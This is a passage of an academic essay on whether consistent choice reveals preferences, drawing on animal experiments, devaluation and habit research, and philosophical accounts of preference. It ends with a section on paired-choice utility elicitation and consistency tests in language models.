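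| Change | Random chooser | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Apple gets cheaper, with compensation | Spends the same share on apple | Capuchins FL and NN spent a larger share; AG did not |
| Food gets dearer | Buys the same amount of water | Rats drank less water |
| Quinine water gets cheaper | Drinks more of it | Three of six rats drank less |
| Wage halved, with half of income free | Works the same amount | All four pigeons worked less |

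The last row assumes that a pigeon choosing at random is equally likely to do any amount of work the session allows. Halving its wage does not change that range, so its average number of pecks stays the same.

Some of the rats choosing between flavoured drinks also pass this comparison. When cherry became cheaper for one rat, its share of presses for cherry rose from about 12 per cent to 58 per cent. Economists treat the Giffen rats' upward-sloping demand curves as an oddity, but these curves are harder to attribute to chance than ordinary ones, because a random chooser would almost never produce an upward slope on average. This evidence is limited, because the effect did not always recur.

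The capuchins' choices between traders who showed different amounts of apple rule out both random choice and inertia. In the first of these experiments, the monkeys learned to favour the trader who showed two pieces. In the second, all five switched to the trader who showed one. Monkeys choosing at random would have split their trades evenly, and monkeys acting from inertia would have stayed with the trader who showed two.

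The ant colonies that ignored decoys are a less certain case, because colonies that rejected the decoy and picked at random between the other two nests would also have split about evenly between them, whether or not a decoy was present. The decoy had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that the colonies were comparing the two good nests.

An animal that does better than a random chooser may still be following a simple rule. When apple became cheaper, the trader selling it showed two pieces on the dish instead of one, so FL and NN may just have gone to the fuller dish more often. An experimenter could check this by charging two discs for a piece of gelatin and raising the budget from 12 discs to 18, so that a monkey could still buy 6 pieces of each food. Each dish would still hold one piece. A monkey that chose the fuller dish would have no reason to divide its trades differently,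 but one that responded to prices should buy more apple and less gelatin.

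## Two further tests: paying a cost and responding to a devalued reward

A capuchin could pass the price test by always going to the fuller dish, without weighing one food against another. Two other lines of research test for more than consistent choices. Animal welfare scientists measure how much an animal will give up to get something, and researchers have since adapted this method to language models. Psychologists make a reward unpleasant and then check whether the animal keeps working for it.

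### Hens and litter

*Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977) reports that hens offered a battery cage or an outdoor run clearly preferred the run, although their earlier experience strongly influenced the choice. A simple choice like this does not show how much a hen cares which one she gets. A person who prefers tea to coffee, for example, may hardly mind getting coffee.

One way to test a preference is to give the preferred option a drawback. Hens like both large cages and litter on the floor, but Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that to get litter they would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn around.

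Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, turned this into a general method, using how hard an animal will work to reach or escape a situation as an index of how it feels about that situation. If an animal keeps working for something as the effort required rises (inelastic demand), Dawkins argues that withholding it is very likely to make the animal suffer. Treating effort as evidence of feeling goes much further than the wage experiments, which used it to measure how an animal trades food against work.

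The measured strength of a preference can depend on the method. *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (Matthews, Temple and Foster, 1994) found that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. Earlier experiments, in which hens chose between food and litter while short of food or time, had found no sign that hens treat litter as a necessity.

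### Mink and heavy doors

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested 16 mink from a stock bred in captivity for more than 70 generations. Each mink lived alone in a standard farm cage with as much food as it wanted. One-way doors led to seven compartments. One compartment had a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, five held a raised platform, a box of hay for nesting, toys, a plastic tunnel, and unfamiliar objects that changed daily, respectively, and the last was empty. The doors swung freely for a week. The experimenters then weighted them, adding a quarter of a kilogram each week until the load reached 1.25 kilograms, more than an average female weighs.

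The experimenters used four measures of value. Elasticity shows how fast visits fall as the door gets heavier, and consumer surplus is the area under the curve of visits against weight. The reservation price is the heaviest door a mink will push, and total expenditure adds up all the weight it pushes. An invented example shows how they can disagree:

| Door weight | Visits to compartment A | Visits to compartment B |
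|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 40 | 8 |
| 0.5 kg | 20 | 8 |
| 1 kg | 10 | 8 |

The mink pushes a total of 30 kilograms to reach A and 14 to reach B, and A also has the larger consumer surplus. But doubling the weight halves the mink's visits to A and does not reduce its visits to B. If the mink gives up on A at 1.25 kilograms and still visits B, then B also has the higher reservation price.

Another problem with elasticity is that it depends on how much effort a resource already takes to reach, according to *Using economic techniques*, a conference abstract on the mink research. A mink had to climb a two-metre tunnel to reach the platform, so a heavier door raised the total effort of a visit by a smaller proportion than it would have without the climb.

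The pool ranked first on all four measures, so its rank does not depend on which of them we trust. The empty compartment is a useful comparison because it shows how hard a mink will work just to wander or have more room.

The experimenters also looked for evidence other than the mink's choices. They blocked access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when they blocked the food and by 34 per cent when they blocked the pool, but it did not rise when they blocked the hay nest or the empty compartment. *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* reports that the two increases did not differ significantly. However, the reported test statistic (t = 2.47) would be significant at the 5 per cent level for 14 animals, so either the statistic or the conclusion is wrong. Cortisol also helps to release energy, and when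 the pool was blocked, it rose most in the mink that became most active. Some of the increase may therefore reflect exertion rather than distress.

### What the price depends on

Later work reproduced the stress response only in part. In *To swim or not to swim*, Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) review one experiment in which cortisol stayed high into the second week without the pool, and another in which mink scrabbled to get in but showed no significant hormone response. They suggest that a blocked door might upset a mink whatever lies behind it, but this fits poorly with the original results, since blocking the nest and the empty compartment had no such effect. They also suggest, more plausibly, that mink may have drunk less without the pool, since they like to drink from it, and that drinking less could raise cortisol by itself.

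A ranking also covers only the options offered. The first experiment had no running wheel, but when mink had to press a lever for access, their demand for a wheel was as inelastic as their demand for swimming water. Mink with unrestricted access to a wheel used it no more when swimming required more lever presses, so the wheel did not substitute for swimming.

How hard an animal works for a resource may also depend on whether it can see or smell that resource. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, point out that cues from a resource could create a motivation that farm animals lack because they never encounter those cues. According to Vinke and colleagues, mink in this experiment worked less for toys that were out of sight, but hiding the water seemed to make little difference. Each condition had only six mink.

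The time available is a more awkward problem, because a weighted door makes an animal work to enter a compartment but not to use it. As the doors got heavier, mink visited the pool less often but swam more on each visit. Counting visits would therefore underestimate how well they kept up their swimming. Sherwin and Nicol (1998), in *A demanding task*, argue that the change is itself informative, since an animal that stays twice as long has to accept a worse schedule for everything else. Limiting the length of each visit would tie effort more closely to use, but it can interrupt behaviour that needs a long bout, a criticism that *The use of demand functions to assess behavioural priorities in farm animals* (2023) discusses. It also favours goods that are worth having in small amounts, such as food. When mink had two hours a day for all the compartments instead of 24, they cut back most on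 those they had used longest, such as the spare nest.

Mink also differ from one another. In one experiment that Vinke and colleagues cite, 14 of 40 mink never entered the water. Mink that have never had a pool do not consistently behave worse than mink that have one, and the reviewers conclude that swimming probably creates its own motivation once a mink has tried it, rather than being an innate need. The door experiment is good evidence that mink which know the pool will work hard to keep it, but weaker evidence that mink without one miss it. A 2025 scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues), nevertheless lists the lack of open water among the hazards to farmed mink.

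### Making the reward unpleasant

A rat that presses a lever hundreds of times for a pellet may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one. Alternatively, past pellets may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat presses without expecting food. In either case, the rat would work for pellets and might satisfy the axioms.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell them apart. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food without having to press. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food by making them ill after they ate it, and gave the others an aversion to the free food in the same way. When all the rats could press the lever again, now without receiving any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the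 others.

Withholding the food in the final test is essential. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned to stop pressing because each press brought something nasty, without knowing what pressing was for. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The second group had been ill too, so illness alone cannot explain why the first group pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the second group's aversion was about as strong as the first group's. In one of the two experiments, the foods had alternated within each session, so the rats had met both in the same setting and only the earned food depended on pressing.

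Satiety, like illness, can devalue a reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up before the test on either the flavour of liquid food they had been earning or another flavour. The mice were about equally full either way. After limited training, they pressed less when they had filled up on the earned flavour.

### When pressing becomes a habit

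Some rats keep pressing a lever for food pellets after the pellets have been devalued. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that such a rat presses even though it would reject the pellet if someone offered it. Psychologists call this behaviour a habit. It is a problem for revealed preference because an observer who saw only the lever pressing would infer that the rat still wanted the food.

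Long training can produce habits, and in some experiments on rats about 360 rewards were enough. The economic experiments often gave more rewards than that, because researchers waited for choices to settle before measuring them. A rat that made 160 nosepokes a day for soymilk, at 4 per helping, would have had 400 helpings by the end of a ten-day block. The steady choices that economists treated as the best evidence of preference may therefore be the most likely to have become habits.

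Habit formation depends on the schedule as well as the number of rewards. Dickinson argues that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a link between how much it does and how much it gets. Habits develop sooner on interval schedules, which weaken that link, than on ratio schedules, which preserve it. Habit is therefore a bigger worry for the matching experiments, in which pigeons pecked interval keys for weeks, than for most of the price and wage experiments. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less if they had just been drinking it.

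Predictable rewards also seem to make habits more likely. Bouton's group rewarded rats for pressing a lever during a tone. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought a reward, but when only about half did, it still depended on the value of the food after about 1,054 rewards. This suggests that gambles should be less likely than fixed prices to produce habits. However, when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, habits developed whether or not every signal brought a reward.

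Habits are also reversible. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a new setting can make an animal sensitive to the outcome again. A sudden price change might do the same. If so, the first days after the change, which experimenters usually discard, would be more informative about what the animal wants.

A drop in pressing after devaluation is stronger evidence than no drop. Rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* responded to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, so insensitivity does not always come from long practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that purposeful actions can look like habits if the procedure does not make the reward unattractive enough. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people in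 the laboratory.

A demand curve alone cannot show whether an animal is acting from habit or from what it currently wants. If a rat had settled on 60 per cent root beer and 40 per cent Collins mix, researchers could test this directly by giving it an aversion to root beer away from the levers, then letting it press them without receiving either drink. If it still made 60 per cent of its presses on the root beer lever, the split would reflect what it had learned to do rather than what it now wanted.

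### Wanting and liking

A rat that passes this test works for food because of the food's current value to it, but that doesn't mean the rat enjoys the food. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", its reaction to receiving the reward. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he keeps the quotation marks because either process can occur without a conscious feeling.

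To measure liking without making the animal work, researchers put a taste directly into its mouth and watch its face. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths. After training that paired the taste with illness, they gaped at it instead, so the licking was not just a fixed reflex to sugar.

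Judged by their effort, these rats placed no value on sugar, although they still seemed to like it. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system makes rats pursue and eat more food without increasing their signs of liking it.

Edmund Rolls does not accept so sharp a division. In his theory, presented in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a single specification of a reward accounts for both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion it has on receiving it. This would be efficient for evolution, and it may describe healthy animals well most of the time. But inferring feelings from effort remains difficult, because the rats without dopamine show that the two do not always match.

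Mason and colleagues justified their method by citing the key role of pleasure in motivating choice. The heavy doors measured how strongly the mink wanted to get to the water, which is some evidence that mink enjoy swimming if wanting and liking normally go together.

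## Does passing the tests show that an agent has preferences?

The rats without dopamine still seemed to like sugar that they would not work for. Whether an animal can also choose one thing while preferring another depends on what a preference is. A preference could be a summary of the animal's choices, a disposition that produces them, or a mental comparison that, together with the animal's beliefs, produces them. The same experiment can support different conclusions under each account.

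### Preference as a summary of choice

Light illustrates Samuelson's comparison between a consumer and a particle that minimises some quantity without having any aims. Light travels about three quarters as fast in water as in air, so a ray from a lamp to a coin at the bottom of a pool arrives sooner by bending at the surface than it would by following a straight line. We can predict the bend from the rule that light takes the fastest path, without supposing that light aims to arrive sooner. Similarly, an economist can use a utility function to predict purchases without supposing that the buyer consults one.

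In their work on animals, Kagel and Battalio doubted that anyone could show by observation that people calculate when they buy things, or that animals lack a more primitive ability of the same kind. They thought we could learn from observation only the conditions under which the theory's predictions fit behaviour.

But how an animal makes its choices has observable consequences, even if a summary of its choices in one experiment leaves them out. A pigeon that ranks total amounts of food will behave differently from one that compares the returns from two keys when one key has a ratio schedule and the other an interval schedule. A devaluation test can also distinguish a rat that presses a lever for food it wants from one that presses out of habit. Light is different, because the quickest-path rule and the ordinary law of refraction always give the same path, so no observation could favour one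 over the other.

A simple summary of choices can also misrepresent preferences, because choices depend on beliefs. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Guala (2019) imagines two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Animals can be mistaken about their options too. In the delay experiments, rhesus monkeys chose the larger reward more often when a cue marked the wait that came after it. Judged by their choices alone, the monkeys became more patient, but they may just have understood the task better.

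*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) replies that economists can account for beliefs when they describe the options. If Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed, we should not list it among the restaurants he is choosing between, so his choice reveals nothing about whether he prefers it to the others. The description of the options then refers to the mind in a limited way, but preference still depends only on what the agent chooses or would choose. The reply works for Tony because we can ask him what he believes. With an animal, an experimenter needs a separate test of belief, such as the cue used with the monkeys.

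Thoma also gives a positive argument for keeping mental states out of the definition. Someone may drink coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting. To represent these choices as consistent, an economist has to distinguish coffee on an ordinary morning from coffee before a meeting. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues against equating such finely described preferences with the ones we use to explain each other's behaviour in everyday life. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends describing the options in whatever detail best captures the choices, and only then asking which mental states explain the pattern. The explanation will usually involve attitudes to particular aspects of the options rather than a ranking of whole options.

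Neural recordings from monkeys choosing between bundles of two drinks show why this order makes sense. The indifference curves describe the monkeys' choices equally well whether the choices depend on neurons that combine information about both drinks or on neurons that each respond to only one.

Critics also object that if "the monkey prefers x" means only that it chooses x, the preference cannot explain the choice, because a summary cannot explain what it summarises. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can bring many facts under one pattern without identifying a cause. This fairly describes the indifference curves, which researchers drew from some choices and used to predict others. It does not support a utility function made up afterwards to fit every choice, because such a function does not bring the choices under one pattern.

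Predicting new choices, however, goes beyond recording past ones. Suppose we say that a monkey would choose the first of two bundles it has never been offered together. If that is true, something about the monkey as it is now must make it true.

### Preference as a disposition

Many philosophers call that something a disposition. Salt is soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve if we put it in water. On this account a preference is real and explains choices, but it does not have to be conscious, and different mechanisms can produce it in different creatures.

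Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, accepts critics' complaint that economic agents are unlike people but denies that this makes those agents unimportant. Ross defines an economic agent as anything whose choices fit a small set of consistency axioms, and says it lasts only as long as its preferences stay the same. On this view, insects are good models because one insect is fairly close to being one agent throughout its life, while a person whose preferences change becomes a new agent. Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, defends the economists' method using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a system will do by assuming it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Real insects are less consistent than Ross's model suggests. Some honeybees had circular preferences, choosing one flower over a second, the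 second over a third, and the third over the first, and lone ants changed their preferences when a decoy was added. Ross could treat a pigeon that reverses its preference as a series of agents, much as Ainslie describes competing interests within one animal, but then no agent could ever be found to reverse its preferences.

Guala calls preferences "belief-dependent dispositions", meaning that the choices they lead to depend on beliefs. The same preference can have several causes. After a bad pepperoni pizza, Tony might refuse the next one because of a feeling in his stomach, another because he remembers being ill, and another out of habit. Guala would say that Tony has the same preference each time. The causes need not be psychological. A hiring committee that votes on candidates in pairs can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. To remove the cycle, we would have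 to change the voting rule, not anybody's reasoning. Guala also attributes preferences to mice, whose work for different kinds of water fits a demand curve, and to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when given electric shocks.

This account covers the widest range of choosers, but it needs a boundary between things that have preferences and things that don't. Guala's evidence for preferences in mice and crabs is that their behaviour changes systematically as experimenters vary costs and benefits. Light also changes its path systematically when we replace the water with glass. But light has nothing like a belief, so misinformation about the water cannot make it take the slower path. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a food it would now refuse is closer to the boundary. It is disposed to press, but what it has learned about the food does not affect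 its pressing. The same question arises for Guala's third case, in which Tony refuses pizza out of habit. If Tony would keep refusing after learning that the pizza had not caused his illness, his refusal would be a poor example of a belief-dependent disposition.

### Preference as a mental comparison

*What Preferences Really Are* (Angner, 2018) summarises the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank alternatives rather than just register a want, subjective because they concern the alternatives as the agent understands them, and total because they take in everything the agent considers relevant. In his view, preferences cause choices in combination with beliefs and the limits on what the agent can do. Angner rejects this account and argues that economists do not need an explicit definition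 of preference.

Hausman's best argument is that we need preferences over things nobody chooses in order to explain and predict choices. A voter chooses only her own vote, but she prefers one winner to another, and that preference helps predict how she will vote when the candidates change. Similarly, a capuchin can choose between two traders but not how much apple each one hands over. To explain its choice, we need to know how it values different amounts of apple and how much it expects each trader to give.

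Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences with electrons. Physicists cannot see electrons, but they treat the tracks in their instruments as evidence of something that also has other effects, rather than treating the word "electron" as shorthand for the tracks. If preferences are like this, choices are only one kind of evidence for them. Another kind is the activity of the monkeys' neurons that distinguished mixtures of juice even when the other bundle was empty.

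The argument shows that a preference could be something beyond choice, but not that every consistent chooser has such a preference. Physicists believe in electrons because many kinds of experiment support their existence, but for most of the animals in the economic experiments, the only evidence of preferences comes from their choices.

Guala's disagreement with Dietrich and List is partly about words. Dietrich and List take a state's role as a sign that it is mental. Beliefs represent the world for an agent and preferences motivate its actions, so a committee or a colony might have mental states if something in it played these roles. Guala replies that calling such states mental would be of no scientific use, because no single science explains the preferences of people, crabs and committees. Hausman has accepted part of Guala's case. He agrees that animals and committees can have preferences,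 in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that the mentalist account applies only to people. This leaves open whether a given animal's dispositions depend on comparisons like ours.

### Consistent choosers that rank nothing

Passing the tests is not sufficient evidence of preference, because agents without preferences can also pass. The random consumer's average purchases satisfy WARP, and so do the purchases of an animal that buys its old bundle again from inertia. Both would fail harder tests, but some mechanical choosers would pass those too. A marble on a tilted tray always rolls into the lowest open cup. If it rolls into cup A when A and B are open, and into B when B and C are open, it will also roll into A when A and C are open. Opening a higher cup never changes where it goes. Its movements satisfy transitivity, regularity and WARP, although the marble does not compare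 the cups.

Afriat's theorem does not rule the marble out, because its proof constructs the utility function from the list of purchases, not from anything inside the buyer. The function shows that we can describe the choices as a ranking, which is all the summary account requires. On the other two accounts, we still need to know what produced the choices.

Even when an animal ranks its options, it may rank them by a different feature than the experimenter thinks. Suppose a pigeon always pecks the brightest key, and the experimenter uses brighter keys for larger meals. The bird's choices are consistent and appear to show a preference for more food. To test this, the experimenter has to assign the larger meals to the dimmer keys and give the bird time to learn the change. If it still pecks the brightest key, it was choosing by brightness rather than meal size.

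### Inconsistent choosers with preferences

Perfect consistency is not necessary for having preferences either. Many people violated GARP when they chose between larger prizes and better chances of winning, but they clearly preferred winning to losing. Guala gives an example in which a buyer's choices form a cycle even though there is a reason for each one. The buyer compares three cars, two at a time, on comfort, speed and price, and always picks the car that is better on two of those criteria.

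| Attribute | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

The buyer prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and so has no single ranking of the three cars. But we can explain and predict all three choices, so it seems wrong to say that the buyer has no preferences.

One way to keep the link between preference and consistency is to treat violations as mistakes and look for the consistent preferences behind them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who do this with people, because this approach assumes that there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person. The assumption needs separate evidence in each case. The rhesus monkeys' response to the cue provided such evidence, but researchers found none for the roundworms with circular preferences.

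We would have no grounds for attributing any preference to an agent whose choices had no pattern. Some regularity is therefore part of the evidence on every account, but none of the axioms specifies exactly how much is required. A failed test may show only that a preference is narrower than we thought, or that it depends on which other options are available.

### Consistency needs a purpose

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If she is offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She has reversed her choice between small and medium because of a slice she did not take, which violates the usual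 axioms of consistent choice. But both choices make sense if she wants as much cake as she can have without seeming greedy.

If the guest takes the medium slice both times, on the other hand, she satisfies the axioms but breaks her own rule. She would make the same choices whether she forgot the rule or never had one, so a record of her choices isn't enough to tell which of them make sense.

Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees that judging consistency requires looking at motives and context, but denies that this conflicts with the standard theory. We can treat the same slice as one option when it is the largest on the plate and as another when it is medium-sized. But the evidence for that description has to come from outside the choices, so Sen's main point still stands.

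Sen's argument is harder to deal with in animals, because we cannot ask a pigeon what it is trying to do. Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings of "rational" that could serve as standards. In economics, behaviour is rational if the choices are consistent enough for some utility function to fit them, no matter which outcomes that function ranks highest. In biology, behaviour is rational if it tends to maximise the animal's success in passing on its genes in the conditions its species evolved in. In psychology and philosophy, a belief or action is rational if it results from appropriate reasoning, so the process matters more than the outcome.

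These standards can conflict. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* discusses an argument by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio that an animal may sensibly try a poorer food source from time to time to check whether it has improved. Its choices can then look intransitive even though they are adaptive. Conversely, a rat that always chose saccharin over food would be consistent but would starve, and neither animal would need to reason to behave as it does.

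Biology provides the kind of outside standard Sen asks for, but an animal's evolutionary interests are not the same as its aims. Natural selection may have given a bird a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, but the bird can want sweetness without wanting energy. Biological rationality can explain why an animal would have a certain preference, but we still need tests on the animal to find out whether it does.

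### The accounts applied to four choosers

We can compare the accounts by applying them to a pigeon that matches its pecks to its rewards, a capuchin that buys more of a food when it is cheaper, an ant colony that chooses a nest, and Becker's consumer, who chooses at random.

| Chooser | Summary of choice | Disposition | Mental comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon on a ratio key and an interval key | Prefers less food for the same work | Favours the key that currently pays better | No evidence that it ranks total amounts of food |
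| Capuchin after a price change | Prefers the bundle it buys | Favours cheaper food or fuller dishes | Plausible but not established |
| Ant colony | Prefers a good nest to a mediocre one | Has the same preference, produced by recruitment | None, unless a colony can have mental states |
| Random consumer | Prefers one bundle to another only if we look at averages | Favours neither good | None |

Disagreement is sharpest over the pigeon. If we take its pecking as a choice between total amounts of food, it prefers 120 rewards an hour to 165. That would be odd for a hungry bird, and it is the wrong conclusion if the bird never compares the totals. It is more accurate to say that the bird tends to favour whichever key has been rewarding it better. To test whether it can rank totals, an experimenter could teach it that one coloured light starts an hour with 120 rewards and another starts an hour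 with 165, with the same number of pecks and the same wait for the first reward. If the bird then chose the second light, we would have reason to think that it prefers more food but fails to get it on the original schedules.

All three accounts are compatible with the idea that the capuchins may have preferences between foods, but they differ on the individual monkeys. On the summary account, AG's preferences are as genuine as those of FL and NN. On the other two, it matters whether AG, which split its discs evenly at both prices, noticed the price at all, and whether FL and NN would still respond to a price change that didn't make one dish fuller. An experimenter could also let a monkey eat as much apple as it wanted, then offer it both traders and record its first choice before it received any more food. If it immediately chose the trader offering the other food, it would be acting on what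 it expected and on how much it now wanted apple. That would support the mentalist account better than many more consistent purchases would.

The ant colony's claim to have preferences seems strongest on the dispositional account. Its response to nests is stable, useful for prediction, and produced by the way scouts recruit one another. Most ants never compare two nests, but this matters no more than the fact that no member of Guala's committee has the committee's preference. A mentalist who requires a comparison in a single mind will say that the colony has no preferences, while one who looks only at functional roles will ask whether anything in the colony works like a belief. An experimenter could test for this by spoiling a nest after the scouts had inspected it. If the colony carried on as before until scouts returned to the nest, and then chose another, its choice would depend on information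 about the nest as well as on its standards for nests. This would strengthen the case for something like belief, but Guala would still doubt that calling it mental explained anything more.

Whether the random consumer appears to have a preference depends on whether we summarise its average purchases or its individual ones. It does have a disposition to spread its choices over everything it can afford, but this favours neither apples nor grapes.

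A real animal that splits its choices evenly is harder to classify, since it may value both options equally or may not compare them at all. We can separate these possibilities by improving one option slightly. If an animal values an apple and a grape equally and also likes nuts, adding a nut to the apple should make it choose the apple and nut nearly every time. A random chooser would still take each option about half the time. An animal that found the two fruits hard to compare might do the same, so the test works best when a separate trial has shown that the animal reliably takes an apple and a nut over an apple alone.

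### Whether getting what it prefers is good for the chooser

Even if an animal prefers one thing to another, getting the preferred thing may not be good for the animal. People can prefer things that make no difference to their own lives, such as the survival of a language they do not speak, or things that harm them. An animal may also strongly prefer something that harms it.

Some philosophers and economists define a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences, and many of them count only the preferences she would have if she were well informed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers several objections to this view. The view works well for a man who would be better off at a particular restaurant and would go there if he knew it was open. It is harder to apply to a pigeon that chooses two seconds of access to grain now over four seconds of access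 later. We can give the bird more experience of the delay, but we do not know what it would mean for a pigeon to understand its whole day's meals and choose accordingly.

The welfare claim also becomes less plausible when less is required for something to count as a preference. If a preference is only a summary of choices, the marble prefers the lowest cup, but nobody thinks that tilting the tray benefits the marble. If a preference is a disposition, an ant colony has preferences about nests, and it may do better in the nest it chooses. But a plant also does better in sunlight, so the benefit to the colony may have nothing to do with satisfying a preference. The claim is most convincing when an animal wants something, knows what it is getting and likes it when it comes, but a consistency test does not provide the evidence needed to show any of these.

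## Consistency tests on language models and where the animal analogy breaks

A language model is a program trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An experimenter can ask it in writing to choose between two outcomes, without building a chamber or supplying food. In paired-choice elicitation, researchers ask thousands of these questions and fit a utility scale to the answers.

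### Asking a model what it prefers

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model to answer with one letter which state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would seem to choose each outcome in a pair half the time.

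They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², since a model does not always give the same answer. The chance that it chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model then chooses x over y 84 per cent of the time, y over z 84 per cent of the time, and x over z 98 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, one scale describes the answers well.

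The fitted utility scale predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed cycles, whereas random choice would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

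Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, much as researchers found neurons in monkeys whose activity followed the indifference curves. Both results show that the information is present, but not that choices depend on it.

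The results rule out random answering, but they do not show that the ranking affects anything except answers to questions about what to choose. The open questions were also about what to choose.

### How far the consistency goes

A language model picks its next word, or part of a word, by scoring every candidate and converting the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities. The proof alone doesn't show that a model has preferences, because it would hold even for a network with arbitrary scores. Evidence of preference depends on whether the scores follow the content of the options.

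To find out, they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with a stated average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They fitted the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β measures risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. For the model Qwen 3 (8B), with β at about 0.0031, they are worth 4.6 and 5.0, so it favours the riskier one. For Ministral 3, with β at about 0.0114, they are worth 3.6 and −3.0, so it favours the safer one. All 12 models were risk-averse. In the seven whose scores the researchers could read, this formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the gaps between scores.

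The models did much worse on tests that changed only how a choice was presented. A score of 1 means full compliance.

| Requirement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has transitive preferences | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a plainly worse third is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

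When the portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, like a rat that prefers the left lever. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this in their other tests by also presenting the options in reverse order. Adding a third option mostly changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, rather than which one it favoured. This shift breaks the constant-ratio rule but is milder than the jays' violation of regularity. Hunger, which may explain some decoy effects in animals, cannot explain this one.

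Asking for prices reveals another inconsistency. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most 400 dollars for one flight and 300 for a second, and both cost 250. The second flight would then have to be 100 dollars cheaper to match the first. If the model's direct answer is 40 dollars, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

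Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies of this kind that did not average out over repeated questions. The models were judging someone else's tastes, so this is only indirect evidence about their own preferences. People also give prices that conflict with their choices, so the result does not distinguish models from people. It does show that a scale fitted to one kind of question may not apply to another.

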